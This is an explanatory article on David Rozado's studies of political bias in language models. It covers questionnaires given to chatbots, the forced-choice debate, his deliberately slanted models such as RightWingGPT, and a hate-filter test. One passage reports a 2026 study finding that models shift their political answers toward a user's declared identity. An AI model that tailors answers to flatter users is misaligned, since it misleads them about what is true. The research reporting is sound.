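# David Rozado's research on political bias in large language models and his Manhattan Institute reports

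## Who David Rozado is and how his papers and reports fit together

David Rozado is a computer scientist at Otago Polytechnic in Dunedin, New Zealand, who measures political bias in artificial intelligence. Since December 2022 he has worked mainly on large language models (LLMs), which learn from large amounts of text to predict the next word or word part, and on the chatbots companies build on them, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. Using several methods, he has found that most chatbots produce text that leans left of centre. He has published this work in academic journals, as preprints (papers posted online before journal review), in a newsletter and through the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank in New York. Newer models have replaced most of those he tested.

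Rozado earned a doctorate in computer science from the Autonomous University of Madrid in 2011, according to his University of Buckingham staff page, *Mr David Rozado*, which lists him as an honorary research fellow. He then spent three years at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, working on brain-computer interfaces and eye tracking, before moving to New Zealand in 2015 to teach data science and machine learning. His publications from 2023 list his affiliation as Te Pūkenga, the national institute the government formed by merging the country's polytechnics. Outside AI, he studies how often words appear in large collections of text. The Free Kiwis! podcast episode *David Rozado* covers his work on terms for prejudice in news media and academic papers.

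Some press coverage calls him a senior fellow of the Manhattan Institute, but the institute's own announcements do not. Its press release *New Report Finds Bias in ChatGPT* (2023) calls him an associate professor at the New Zealand institute, *New Report Highlights Political Bias in AI Amid Historic Trump Administration Investment* (2025) calls him a "researcher", and *New Report* (2026) describes him as "of Otago Polytechnic in New Zealand". The Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford where he presented his findings in March 2025, also introduced him by his polytechnic post. This suggests that he is an outside author rather than a member of staff, though press releases may not list all his affiliations.

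The funding for the institute's reports is less clear. The institute is a nonprofit that asks for donations to support its scholars' work. Neither Rozado's first brief for it nor the preprint version of his 2025 report contains a funding statement. His 2023 journal paper on ChatGPT declares no conflict of interest. He has posted the prompts, the models' responses and the labels for the 2025 report in an open archive, so readers who distrust the institute can check that work themselves.

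### The 2020 study of word embeddings

Rozado's interest in the subject predates chatbots. In April 2020 the journal PLOS ONE published his *Wide range screening of algorithmic bias in word embedding models*. A word embedding stores the meaning of each word as a list of numbers, typically 300, which a program computes from the words that appear near it in a large body of text. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar lists. Each list defines an arrow in space, and directions in that space often correspond to recognisable ideas, such as male and female or rich and poor.

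To measure associations, Rozado built an axis for each trait. For gender, he added the vectors for words such as "man" and "men" and scaled the sum to length one, giving *m*. He did the same with "woman" and "women" to get *f*. The axis is the difference between the two, also scaled to length one: *g* = (*f* − *m*) / |*f* − *m*|. Any other word *w* is scored by the product *w* · *g*, which shows how far it falls towards either end. "Midwife" falls on the female side and "priest" on the male side. He built further axes for ethnicity, age, class, religion and politics. He then took 3,623 words that people had already labelled positive or negative, scored each on every axis, and computed the rank correlation between label and score. A correlation of zero would mean that positive words tend towards neither end more than negative words do.

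He ran this on seven existing embeddings built from sources that included Google News, Wikipedia, Twitter and general web pages. In all seven, negative words fell towards the conservative end of the political axes and positive words towards the liberal end. Negative words were also associated more with Muslims than with Christians, and with old age, working- and middle-class status and, in most of the models, given names popular among African Americans. On most gender axes, positive words fell towards the female end, contrary to the emphasis of earlier research. Sixteen other word lists gave very similar results, with an average correlation of 0.84 between lists, and dropping a random quarter of the words that defined an axis hardly changed the scores.

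Words labeled negative can express pity ("sufferer") or blame ("uncompassionate"), so Rozado compared the political axis with 3,872 pairs of opposites from a dictionary database. The conservative end lined up with words for bad character, such as "intolerant" and "uneducated", not with words for suffering.

These correlations describe the texts used to train the embeddings. They cannot show whether an association comes from writers' hostility or from the subjects that come up when people write about conservatives. The political axis was also a weaker measure than the gender axis. Professions' positions on the political axis matched campaign donations only mildly, while their positions on the gender axis closely matched the share of women in each profession. Rozado followed the field in using "bias" for any unequal association, whatever its cause, but argued that the word covered too many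 different things.

He also searched the literature and found 28 papers on bias in embeddings, of which 26 mentioned gender and none mentioned political orientation. He suggested that the liberal leanings of universities might partly explain the gap, but conceded that this would not explain why researchers had also neglected bias against religious minorities. He described himself as "almost certainly infused with biases". The gap in the literature led him to test ChatGPT for political bias when it appeared. He told Kearns in *Q+A*, a 2023 interview for the conservative campus news site Campus Reform, that this was "an obvious next step".

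### How developers make a chatbot

An embedding only stores associations between words, while a chatbot writes answers, which developers shape in stages. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, Rozado (2025) separates these stages because the political results differ between them. Developers first train a model on a vast collection of raw web documents until it predicts well which token (a word or part of a word) comes next. The resulting base model can continue a text but has not learned to answer questions, so it may respond to a question with more questions, as a web page might. Companies therefore seldom offer base models to the public as chatbots.

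The developer then fine-tunes the base model by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Human contractors write many of these to show what a helpful reply looks like. Reinforcement learning from feedback often follows, in which people or another AI system rate the model's answers, and training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. The result is the kind of conversational model that most users interact with.

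A political leaning could enter at any of these points. Web text may contain more of one viewpoint than another. Contractors may write examples that reflect their own assumptions, and raters may reward what they think their employer wants to hear, without anyone intending a political result. Outsiders rarely know enough about a commercial model's training to distinguish these causes. Fine-tuning is cheap enough for an outsider to try, and Rozado used it to make RightWingGPT, a deliberately right-leaning model.

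### What a political orientation test is

Rozado first measured political bias in language models with political orientation tests designed for people. These are multiple-choice questionnaires that place the person answering on one or more political scales. According to *Danger in the Machine* (Rozado, 2023), his first brief for the Manhattan Institute, the questions usually cover economic policy, social issues, foreign policy and civil liberties, and a scoring rule turns the answers into a label such as liberal, conservative or libertarian. The Political Compass Test gives one score for economic views and another for social views, while the iSideWith quiz shows how far a person agrees with each political party. Many of these tests are popular web quizzes rather than academic instruments. For a later and larger study, *The political preferences of LLMs* (Rozado, 2024), he chose most of the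 tests by their rank in Google's search results and two for their academic background.

To give such a test to a chatbot, the researcher types in each question with its permitted answers and enters the chatbot's picks in the quiz. This format is called forced choice because the model must select from the list. Few users question chatbots this way, and much of the later argument over Rozado's results is about the difference between this format and ordinary use. A score near the centre can come from steady moderation or from strong answers in opposite directions that cancel out.

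### The first tests of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Rozado published his first results on Substack, a newsletter platform, on 5 December, and UnHerd (2022), a British online magazine, covered them two days later. ChatGPT's answers had broadly matched a left-liberal outlook, and one test placed it among "establishment liberals". Rozado thought the most likely cause was that the training text over-represented established sources of information. When UnHerd's reporter repeated one item, "The freer the market, the freer the people", ChatGPT answered "Strongly disagree" instead of the "Disagree" Rozado had received. Both answers reject the statement, but many tests score them differently. Rozado also wrote for the libertarian magazine Reason about ChatGPT's results on four quizzes.

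*ChatGPT has left-wing bias*, an article on the technology news site The Decoder, describes three rounds of Rozado's testing. In late December he repeated his four tests and wrote in his newsletter that ChatGPT's answers had moved towards the centre on three of them, a number he later gave as two. He inferred that OpenAI had moderated the system, and welcomed the change. In January 2023 he gave a newer version of ChatGPT 15 tests, 14 of which placed it on the left. He then described the December findings as preliminary and drawn from limited data. With only four tests and few repetitions in December, he could not reliably tell a change in the product from ordinary variation in its answers.

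### From journal to think tank and back

Rozado published results from the January round twice in March 2023, in a journal article, *The Political Biases of ChatGPT* (*Social Sciences*, 2023), and in a brief, *Danger in the Machine*, which the institute announced on 14 March. Both report the same 15 questionnaires, so the brief's result of 14 out of 15 does not replicate the article's. The brief also describes how Rozado made RightWingGPT and reports a test of OpenAI's filter for hateful comments, using sentences built from 356 negative adjectives that he took from his 2020 study.

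Rozado in turn cited the institute's brief in *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), where he introduces an experiment in steering models by fine-tuning. He posted the preprint in February 2024, and PLOS ONE published the paper on 31 July. In between, on 20 June, the Manhattan Institute (2024) announced his analysis of political bias in Wikipedia, which bears on chatbots because developers train them on Wikipedia's articles. That October the Centre for Policy Studies, a British think tank, published his report on AI and European politics.

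The Manhattan Institute published *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* as a report on 23 January 2025, and it appeared on the preprint server arXiv in March. In the arXiv version, Rozado still calls it a "report", cites both of his earlier institute publications alongside his journal papers, and reuses deliberately slanted models as points of comparison. In May 2025 he described a study of hiring decisions in his newsletter, *Rozado's Visual Analytics*, under a title that named the effects of candidates' gender and the order in which they appear. Both effects appear again in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, an institute report published on 8 January 2026, in which Rozado extends the question to other choices between two people.

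| Date | Work | Outlet | Review status |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | *Wide range screening of algorithmic bias in word embedding models* | PLOS ONE | Peer-reviewed |
| March 2023 | *The Political Biases of ChatGPT* | *Social Sciences* | Peer-reviewed |
| March 2023 | *Danger in the Machine* | Manhattan Institute | Think-tank brief |
| February and July 2024 | *The political preferences of LLMs* | Preprint, then PLOS ONE | Peer-reviewed in the July version |
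| June 2024 | *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?* | Manhattan Institute | Think-tank report |
| October 2024 | *The Politics of AI* | Centre for Policy Studies | Think-tank report |
| January and March 2025 | *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* | Manhattan Institute, then arXiv | Think-tank report, then preprint |
| May 2025 | *The Strange Behavior of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* | Newsletter and preprint | Preprint |
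| January 2026 | *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* | Manhattan Institute | Think-tank report |

Rozado's questionnaire results and 2024 fine-tuning experiment went through journal review. The Manhattan Institute first published his test of OpenAI's filter, his Wikipedia analysis and his 2025 ranking of chatbots without journal review.

The institute's press releases also put the findings in a political context that Rozado's own text lacks. The March 2023 release warns that the Biden administration's work on equity could build further bias into federal agencies' AI systems, a point the brief does not make. The January 2025 release presents the report as a timely companion to the $500 billion AI infrastructure investment that the Trump administration had just announced. The version Rozado posted in March does not mention the investment.

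## Political questionnaires given to chatbots

### Fifteen tests of ChatGPT

In *The Political Biases of ChatGPT*, Rozado gave ChatGPT 15 political tests, often adding "please choose one of the following" to push it to pick an answer. Fourteen tests placed it on the left, including one that matched it with the Socialist Party. The exception was the Nolan Test, which scores economic and personal issues separately and rated ChatGPT a moderate. When Rozado asked ChatGPT directly about its politics, it usually replied that it had none.

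The result of 14 out of 15 is weaker evidence than it seems because the tests are not fully independent. Six come from one website, IDRlabs, and two of those are English and Spanish versions of the same quiz. Rozado could repeat the tests only a few times because he worked by hand under OpenAI's usage limits. He called the variation between repeats mild.

The larger set of tests makes the left lean more certain, but it cannot show whether scores on the original four tests returned to their starting levels, so it does not settle whether the shift Rozado had reported in December was real. In the Manhattan Institute brief, Rozado mistakenly wrote that all 15 tests used the 9 January version of ChatGPT. The result for the Pew Research Center's quiz came from the 15 December version, because the January version refused to answer some of the questions. The error barely affects the total, but it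 hides the fact that ChatGPT had begun to refuse questions it had answered a few weeks earlier, a change that the political scores did not record.

The brief also gives sample answers, including opposition to the death penalty and support for abortion and higher taxes on the wealthy. In the subtitle of its press release, the Manhattan Institute contrasted the finding with ChatGPT's "claims of neutrality". In his advice, Rozado distinguishes facts from values. He wrote that an AI system may state that vaccines do not cause autism, because the evidence is conclusive. On abortion, immigration quotas or the death penalty, it should not take sides but should offer users a range of legitimate views. In the journal article he allowed some exceptions, provided the system declares its value judgement and gives reasons.

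Many test items mix questions of fact with questions of value. Whether corporations exploit developing countries, for example, depends on both facts about wages and a judgement about fairness. Rozado also recommends that chatbots present both sides of an issue, but the tests have no way to credit this. The Political Compass Test offers four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option, so a chatbot that gave both sides of every statement could not complete it.

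### The 2024 study, from prompt to score

By December 2023, Rozado could automate the testing. For *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, he gave 11 tests to 24 conversational models, including GPT-4, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, Twitter's Grok and several open models. Each model took each test ten times, for a total of 2,640 tests and 96,240 questions.

Rozado's script starts a new chat for each questionnaire item, such as the Political Compass statement "The freer the market, the freer the people", so that earlier answers cannot influence later ones. It puts the statement and its four allowed answers between an opening phrase and a closing phrase, drawn at random from lists of 18 and 28 respectively. A closing phrase such as "I select the answer:" nudges the model to choose.

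Because the model may reply in several sentences, a second model, OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, matches each reply to an allowed answer, such as "disagree". Rozado labelled 119 replies himself and agreed with the automated labels in 93% of cases. If a reply contains no usable answer, the script repeats the question up to ten times. After that it leaves the item blank or, on the three tests that do not accept blanks, picks an answer at random, which happened only 105 times.

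The website then converts the 62 answers into two coordinates. Its formula is secret, but the researchers behind *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) reconstructed it by submitting answers and observing the scores. Each coordinate is a weighted sum:

*C* = *c* + Σ *w*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ)

Here *c* is a constant and *w*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ) is the number of points that answer *a*ᵢ to item *i* adds. On average, changing the answer to an economic item from one extreme to the other moves the economic score by 1.11 points, and the same change to a social item moves the social score by 0.47 points. Each economic item has a larger effect because far fewer items count toward the economic score. Both scales run from −10 to 10, with the left and libertarian ends negative. Rozado averaged each model's ten runs to get its position.

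He reported effect sizes as Cohen's *d*, which is the distance between the models' mean and the neutral point divided by the standard deviation across models. By convention, 0.8 counts as large. The table gives the main results for tests with numerical axes.

| Test and axis | Neutral point | Mean of 24 models | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Compass, economic | 0 | −3.69 | −2.13 |
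| Political Compass, social | 0 | −4.19 | −2.57 |
| Political Spectrum Quiz, left to right | 0 | −3.19 | −2.03 |
| Political Coordinates Test, left to right | 0 | −11.43 | −1.07 |
| Eysenck Political Test, social democrat to conservative | 0 | −11.68 | −1.61 |
| World's Smallest Political Quiz, economic | 50 | 33.25 | −1.05 |
| World's Smallest Political Quiz, personal | 50 | 70.79 | 0.94 |
| Nolan Test, economic | 50 | No significant difference | – |
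| Nolan Test, personal | 50 | 57.35 | 0.86 |

Quizzes that match people with parties gave similar results. On the American edition of iSideWith, the models' answers matched the Democratic and Green parties significantly better than the Republican and Libertarian parties. On the British edition, they matched Labour, the Liberal Democrats and Sinn Féin better than the Conservatives and the Democratic Unionists.

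The Nolan Test was again the exception and classed most of the models as centrist. It has the same two kinds of axis as the World's Smallest Political Quiz, which classed most of the same models as progressive, so the difference must lie in the questions or their scoring. Rozado had picked the Nolan Test for its academic background, so he could not easily dismiss it as a poor web quiz. He offered no explanation and called for more work on whether such tests are valid. Others have relied on the agreement among the remaining tests. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) cites Rozado's study as a reason to use the Political Compass alone, although the Nolan result suggests that the choice of test can matter more than this agreement implies.

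### Why the base-model scores settle little

Rozado gave the same tests to five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families, and they scored close to the centre. These scores could have been evidence that the left lean of chatbots comes from the further training developers use to build them from base models.

The data are too poor for that inference. On average, 42% of the base models' replies contained no usable answer, against 11% for the conversational models. When gpt-3.5-turbo did assign labels to replies, they matched Rozado's own reading only 56% of the time in a sample of 110. The final scores were mostly indistinguishable from those he got by choosing answers at random. A model that picks answers without regard to the question will score near the centre whatever views its training text contains.

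In the first preprint, Rozado hypothesized that political preferences enter models mostly after pretraining. In the published version, he called the base-model results "suggestive but ultimately inconclusive" and offered a rival explanation: the lean is already latent in the web text and appears only once politically neutral fine-tuning has taught the model to answer questions. His data cannot distinguish between the two explanations. The models he deliberately slanted for the same paper show that fine-tuning can create a lean, but not that it did so in commercial products. Even so, in his newsletter summary he wrote of the "critical role" of fine-tuning, whereas in the published abstract he wrote only of its "potential". In both texts he warned against taking the results as evidence that companies slant their models deliberately.

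Base models again scored near the centre in a 2025 repeat of three of the tests. By then Rozado's other measurements, based on open-ended text, had shown a very mild left lean in base models, and he suggested that incoherent answers had blurred the questionnaire scores.

### The dispute over forced choice

The main challenge to this method appeared within weeks of the 2024 preprint. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) reviewed 12 papers that had used the Political Compass on language models, including three of Rozado's publications. Ten of the 12 used prompts meant to make the model pick one of the four answers. Röttger and colleagues argued that if a model takes a side only when forced to, the side it picks is weak evidence about the model.

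They tested this on ten models. Without the extra instruction to choose, four models gave no valid answers, and even the most compliant failed to give one for about a quarter of the statements. The team then read 100 of the invalid replies. In 95% of them the model stressed that it could not express an opinion, and in 63% it argued both sides. Only 6% were outright refusals. Most of the replies counted as invalid therefore resemble the balanced treatment Rozado had asked for in his brief.

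The wording of the prompt also affected the models' answers. When the team asked GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion instead of asking how it "perceives" each statement, its position moved from (−1.5, −1.9) to (−3.2, −4.4). That is farther than the distance the Political Compass website put between Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020. Across ten wordings, GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 statements, and a small Mistral model did so on 14. Both models still stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart under every wording.

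In the last experiment, the team removed the answer list and asked for free text, such as a blog post, that took a clear stance. On about a third of the statements, GPT-3.5 and Mistral mostly agreed in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed in free text. No statement shifted from disagreement to agreement. About two-thirds of GPT-3.5's changes on economic items, and 70% of Mistral's, went from left to right, while most changes on social items went towards the libertarian end. A general tendency to disagree in free text may partly explain these shifts.

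Rozado replied in the published version of his paper that the supposed spinning arrow "consistently points in a similar direction" across retakes, models and tests. For each model and test, he had computed the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the ten scores divided by their mean. The median was 8.03%, despite the random phrases around each item. He accepted the criticism of forced choice as "more valid" and called for studies of long, open-ended answers. In January 2025, he wrote in his newsletter that forcing a model to choose does not accurately reflect typical use.

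### What stable scores can show

The two sets of results are compatible, because the experiments varied the wording differently. Röttger and colleagues kept one wording for all 62 statements, so any effect of that wording built up over the whole test. Rozado drew new phrases for every item, so their effects tended to cancel out. His runs would therefore be expected to differ little even if single answers were quite sensitive to phrasing. The coefficient of variation is also an awkward measure here, since it depends on where the scale's zero is. The same spread looks small on a scale from 0 to 100 and large on one centred on zero.

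A replication that Rozado mentions only briefly provides better evidence. He removed the closing phrases, lowered the randomness setting and allowed longer replies. The share of invalid replies from conversational models rose from 11% to 20%, but the models' scores hardly changed. This suggests that the closing phrases did not create the lean. But the prompts still listed the permitted answers, so the replication does not show what the models would write without that list.

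His retries also mean that a model's score doesn't reflect how often it refuses to answer. GPT-4 gave invalid replies 33% of the time, mostly because it said it had no political preferences. If each attempt had an independent one-in-three chance of failing, ten failures in a row would occur about once in 59,000 items. Refusals may cluster on certain topics, but a model that often declines will still end up with a nearly complete answer sheet, while a user who asks only once may well get a refusal.

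The stability of the scores shows that the leftward direction of multiple-choice answers is not noise, which answers part of the objection. The critics' own experiment supports Rozado on this point, because both models stayed in one quarter of the chart. A stable score can still be a poor guide to what a model writes in an essay or a policy summary.

The number of models also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Rozado's significance tests treat the 24 models as independent cases, which gives a p-value below one in a billion for the economic axis of the Political Compass. He left out near-identical versions of the same model, but his sample still includes several models from the Llama 2 and Mistral series and more than one each from OpenAI and Anthropic. He also raised the possibility that developers had trained other chatbots on ChatGPT's output, though he doubted this could explain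 every case. Related models tend to score alike, which shrinks the standard deviation and inflates *d*.

The test statistic equals *d* multiplied by the square root of the number of cases, or about 10.4 for 24 models. By a rough calculation, it would fall to about 5.2 if there were only six independent families with the same mean and spread. That is still unlikely to be chance, so the evidence supports a lean among these models. It does not support the extreme probabilities or the idea that 24 developers reached the same result independently.

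### Asking a model to answer as a partisan

In 2023, Fabio Motoki and two colleagues asked an OpenAI model to answer the Political Compass as itself, as an average Democrat and as an average Republican. They did this in each of 100 rounds, with the statements in random order, and compared the answers directly instead of using the website's scoring. The model's default answers correlated at 0.96 with its Democrat answers and at −0.12 with its Republican ones.

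Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2023), in *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?*, objected that the model tested was older than those then behind ChatGPT, and that the prompt required a fixed output format that left no room to decline. When they put the 62 statements to ChatGPT plainly, GPT-4 declined to give an opinion on 52 and GPT-3.5 on 33. When they required a multiple-choice answer, both versions responded directly about 80% of the time. They also reported Colin Fraser's finding that if the prompt asks for the Republican's answer before the Democrat's, the model's "own" answers mostly agree with the Republican's. This order effect seriously weakens the partisan comparison. It affects Rozado's study less, because that study gave each item its own chat and made no such comparison, but the objection to forced choice applies to both.

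### Retests in 2025 and 2026

Rozado has continued to use questionnaires for quick updates. In January 2025 he reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek had political preferences similar to those of American models. On 22 April he published the results of four tests given to leading models. He wrote that the models still leaned left, although Grok-3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, came closer to the centre on average. He added that such tests are only one way to study political bias in models.

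Other groups have found the same leftward lean using larger sets of models or questions. According to a review in *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026), Yang and colleagues found that 76% of 43 models favoured the Democratic side in the 2024 presidential race. In 2025 the testing company Promptfoo put 2,500 political statements to leading models. All scored left of centre, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 was the closest to neutral.

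In the workshop paper *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) counted non-answers and concluded that ordinary chatbots are far less ideological than earlier studies had claimed. They wrote 105 statements on American economic and social policy and asked models to reply freely about how far they agreed. Another model sorted the replies into four levels of agreement or "prefer not to answer". ChatGPT 3.5 took no clear stance in 92.55% of cases, and a small Llama model in 55.02%.

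Their figures on avoidance support the case against forced choice, but there is little evidence for their broader conclusion. They call the work a pilot study, and it covers only two unmodified models, one from ChatGPT's first months and the other very small. The team judged the models balanced because the replies that took a stance scored between those of versions fine-tuned to be liberal and conservative. Almost any ordinary model would score between those versions, even one with a moderate lean.

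The most informative of the newer studies, Törnberg and Schimmel's *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), varied who was asking. In April 2026 it tested six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on the Political Compass, Pew's typology quiz and 1,540 questions from Pew's opinion surveys. With no information about the asker, all six models leaned left on all three. Their answers were closer to those of real Democrats than to those of real Republicans on 70–77% of the 500 most divisive survey questions.

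The researchers then added one sentence in which the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican. The share closer to Democrats fell to between 14% and 43%, and five of the six models crossed to the right of centre on the Political Compass. GPT-5 went from −1.07 to +0.47 on a scale from −2 to 2. When the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat, the average shift was one-eighth as large. When asked which answer the person wanted to hear, the models chose the Democrats' preferred answer 75% of the time, even when the prompt gave no identity. Törnberg and Schimmel infer that part of the measured lean is sycophancy, a tendency to give users the answer they seem to want. They accept that some models may also have read the claim to be a conservative Republican as an instruction to sound conservative.

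They also checked the Political Compass and found that agreement counts as right-wing on 36 statements and left-wing on only 20. A model that tends to agree with everything would therefore score further right, which they think makes the left-leaning scores more convincing. But a model that tends to disagree would score further left, and GPT-3.5 and Mistral mostly disagreed when Röttger and colleagues let them write freely.

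The paper's implication for Rozado's questionnaire results is narrower than its title suggests. His prompts gave no identity, so his scores describe how models answer when told nothing about the user. Törnberg and Schimmel tried three ordinary identities on the 30 most divisive questions: a student doing civics homework, a retiree and an "ordinary American". The models' answers to the student matched their default answers. Their answers to the retiree and the "ordinary American" were slightly further right, by less than a tenth of the shift for a declared conservative.

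## Experiments that retrain a model or swap an identity label

Rozado has also run experiments that change one thing and measure the effect. In some, he retrained OpenAI models on political text to see whether he could give them a political lean. In others, he gave models the same sentence or résumé with only the group or name changed, so any consistent difference in the responses had to come from that change.

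### RightWingGPT

In February 2023 Rozado announced RightWingGPT, a fine-tuned version of OpenAI's Davinci model, a close relative of the model behind ChatGPT. According to his description in Marginal Revolution's *RightWingGPT* (2023), he wanted it to favor Christian morality, low taxes, a strong military, patriotism, and trading some civil liberties for protection from crime and terrorism. He chose these views as the mirror image of ChatGPT's. He imagined a chart with economic views on the horizontal axis and social views on the vertical axis, folded along the line *y* = −*x*. The fold moves a point (*x*, *y*) to (−*y*, −*x*), so a left-libertarian score of (−4, −5) becomes an authoritarian-right score of (5, 4).

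The training data included 354 right-leaning answers to questions from 11 political tests, along with longer answers to open questions. Rozado counted 489 of these longer answers in his newsletter post, which is quoted at length in the forum thread *The Crazy Years*. In the Manhattan Institute brief a month later, he counted 224 and didn't explain the difference. He curated the answers by hand and drew partly on conservative writers such as Thomas Sowell and Roger Scruton. He then used another OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, to rephrase the material, which gave him 5,282 pairs of prompts and answers. Computing for the whole project cost less than $300.

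A chart in the brief places ChatGPT and RightWingGPT on opposite sides of the Political Compass. Rozado wrote that he scored the model on different tests from those he used in training. That rules out training on the Political Compass questions, which would have made the chart little more than a record of memorised answers, but neither text names the 11 tests. Using separate tests is still only a partial check, because most of these tests ask about the same issues, such as taxes and abortion, so the questions were probably new in wording more often than in subject. Rozado also let a few people of his choosing talk to the model, and all of them agreed that it leaned right.

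### Three models and a public website

Steve McIntosh, a political philosopher who co-founded the think tank Institute for Cultural Evolution, read about RightWingGPT and proposed a joint project to Rozado. *How artificial intelligence can be used to reduce polarization* (Rozado and McIntosh, 2023) describes their free website, which answers every prompt three times, from the left, from the right and from a "depolarizing" viewpoint. Rozado fine-tuned gpt-3.5-turbo to build a separate model for each viewpoint, and reported the training data and test results in his 2024 paper on political preferences.

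| Model | Main human-written sources | Snippets | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeftWingGPT | *The Atlantic*, *The New Yorker*, Bill McKibben, Joseph Stiglitz | 34,434 | 7.6 million |
| RightWingGPT | *National Review*, *The American Conservative*, Roger Scruton, Thomas Sowell | 31,848 | 6.8 million |
| DepolarizingGPT | Institute for Cultural Evolution, McIntosh's book *Developmental Politics* | 14,293 | 17.1 million |

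Rozado sorted publications into left and right using ratings from AllSides, a company that rates media bias. The right-wing sources included City Journal, the Manhattan Institute's magazine. He also used gpt-3.5-turbo to generate answers with the intended slant for all three models. He told Fox News in *Get ready for RightWingGPT and LeftWingGPT* that the two partisan models were trained without "sources with deranged viewpoints", so they reflect the views of established magazines and authors more than the full range of opinion on either side.

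On the 11 tests Rozado had given to commercial chatbots, RightWingGPT moved right, LeftWingGPT moved left and DepolarizingGPT scored closer to the centre. He judged that DepolarizingGPT's score was central because its answers were consistently moderate, whereas the base models had scored near the centre because their opposing answers cancelled out.

DepolarizingGPT's central score does not make it neutral, because its human-written material came from one think tank and its co-founder. Rozado and McIntosh said its answers are meant to go beyond centrism by combining values from both sides, and admitted that some fall short. McIntosh later announced in *Announcing an Update to DepolarizingGPT The 3-Answer Political AI Chatbot* that the depolarizing answer now uses GPT-4o, so the 2024 scores do not describe the updated version.

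### What a deliberate slant can show

Other researchers have repeated the basic result on models that anyone can download. Agiza, Mostagir and Reda (2024), in *PoliTune*, slanted Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B using posts from Truth Social for the right and from Democratic-leaning Reddit forums for the left. A larger Llama model filtered the posts, then wrote an instruction for each one and two opposing answers to it. The team trained the small models to prefer the answer with the intended slant, a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). They trained only a small set of added weights, which took a single graphics processor.

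Agiza and colleagues measured their models with the Political Compass and with a score from 0 (left) to 20 (right) that GPT-4 gave to answers to five prompts, although the published list repeats one prompt. Both measures moved in the intended direction. Training on raw text without instructions was much less effective at moving the Political Compass score. This matters for Rozado's 2024 models because he mixed magazine prose with artificial answers to political questions and reported only the totals. The artificial answers may have caused much of the shift in his models.

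*Digital Pantheon* (2026) describes a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model that speaks as a political party in simulated coalition talks. Its developers reached a similar view of what training has to do. They first fine-tuned the model on example answers, which taught it to say "we will" instead of "the party proposes". They argue that this stage adds a style on top of a habit of encyclopedic neutrality, so they then used DPO to make neutral or opposing answers less likely. Fine-tuning alone was enough to shift the questionnaire answers of Rozado's models, but a model can give the intended answers without holding its position when someone argues back.

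Rozado's retraining experiments don't show where commercial chatbots got their political lean, because he chose his training text for its politics, while companies mostly choose examples of helpful and harmless answers. He suggested that commercial models may acquire a lean less directly, by extending cultural norms from their training examples to political questions that the training didn't cover.

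Later research makes such side effects plausible. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) reports that fine-tuning often shifted models' scores significantly, whatever the training text was about. For Mistral, every fine-tuning task, including the control tasks, shifted scores significantly on both axes. A shift after fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence by itself that political content caused it. Rozado's two partisan models provide stronger evidence because they moved in opposite directions, in line with their training texts. His evidence for DepolarizingGPT is weaker because he had no version trained on unrelated text for comparison.

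There is also evidence that partisan patterns don't come only from the final training. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) examines Llama 3.1 and concludes that alignment training, which is meant to make a model's answers fit human values, gave it a neutral surface but left partisan structure inside. But amplifying that structure sometimes produced left-leaning text where the researchers expected right-leaning text. In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025), researchers shifted models' political answers without retraining by altering the output of selected attention heads, the components that determine which earlier words influence the next one. Both results fit Rozado's rival explanation, that the lean is latent in the base model, at least as well as they fit the idea that companies add it later.

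The experiment has held up better as a warning about partisan chatbots. In the brief, Rozado argued that cheap fine-tuning would let people build chatbots that confirm their own views, which could increase polarization. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable* notes that conservative social media companies have since launched Gab AI and Truth Search to counter what they see as liberal bias.

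### The 2023 test of OpenAI's hate filter

Rozado's first label-swap experiment on an AI product tested OpenAI's moderation system, a separate model that scores text for hate, threats and other violations so that an application can block it. He combined 356 negative adjectives with 19 sentence templates to make 6,764 sentences, then repeated the full set for each demographic group, changing only the group's name. Differences in the average hate score therefore could not come from harsher wording about one group.

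The system scored comments about women as more hateful than the same comments about men. The choice between "women" and "men" accounted for 7.8% of the variation in scores (eta squared, η² = 0.078). With two groups of equal size, that corresponds to a Cohen's *d* of about 0.58, a medium difference.

Comments about liberals also scored higher than the same comments about conservatives, and comments about Democrats scored higher than those about Republicans. The effect sizes were 0.066 for ideology and 0.024 for party. These are harder to interpret than the figure for gender because Rozado calculated the ideology figure across eight labels and the party figure across four, so both include differences between near-synonyms as well as the gap between left and right. In each matched pair, such as "leftists" and "rightists", the left-wing label scored higher. But "right-wing people" scored higher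 than "leftists", so the choice of noun could affect the score more than the political side did.

Rozado thought the filter tended to protect groups that the left sees as disadvantaged. Disabled, black and gay people were near the top of his ranking, and wealthy people were at the bottom. He acknowledged exceptions. Democrats are not usually thought of as disadvantaged, yet they scored above Republicans, while elderly people, poor people and those with little education received relatively little protection. He did not discuss other exceptions in his chart, such as white people ranking above Native Americans and "people without a disability" ranking above white people. The last result suggests that the filter reacted partly to words such as "disability" that often appear in abusive text, regardless of who the target was.

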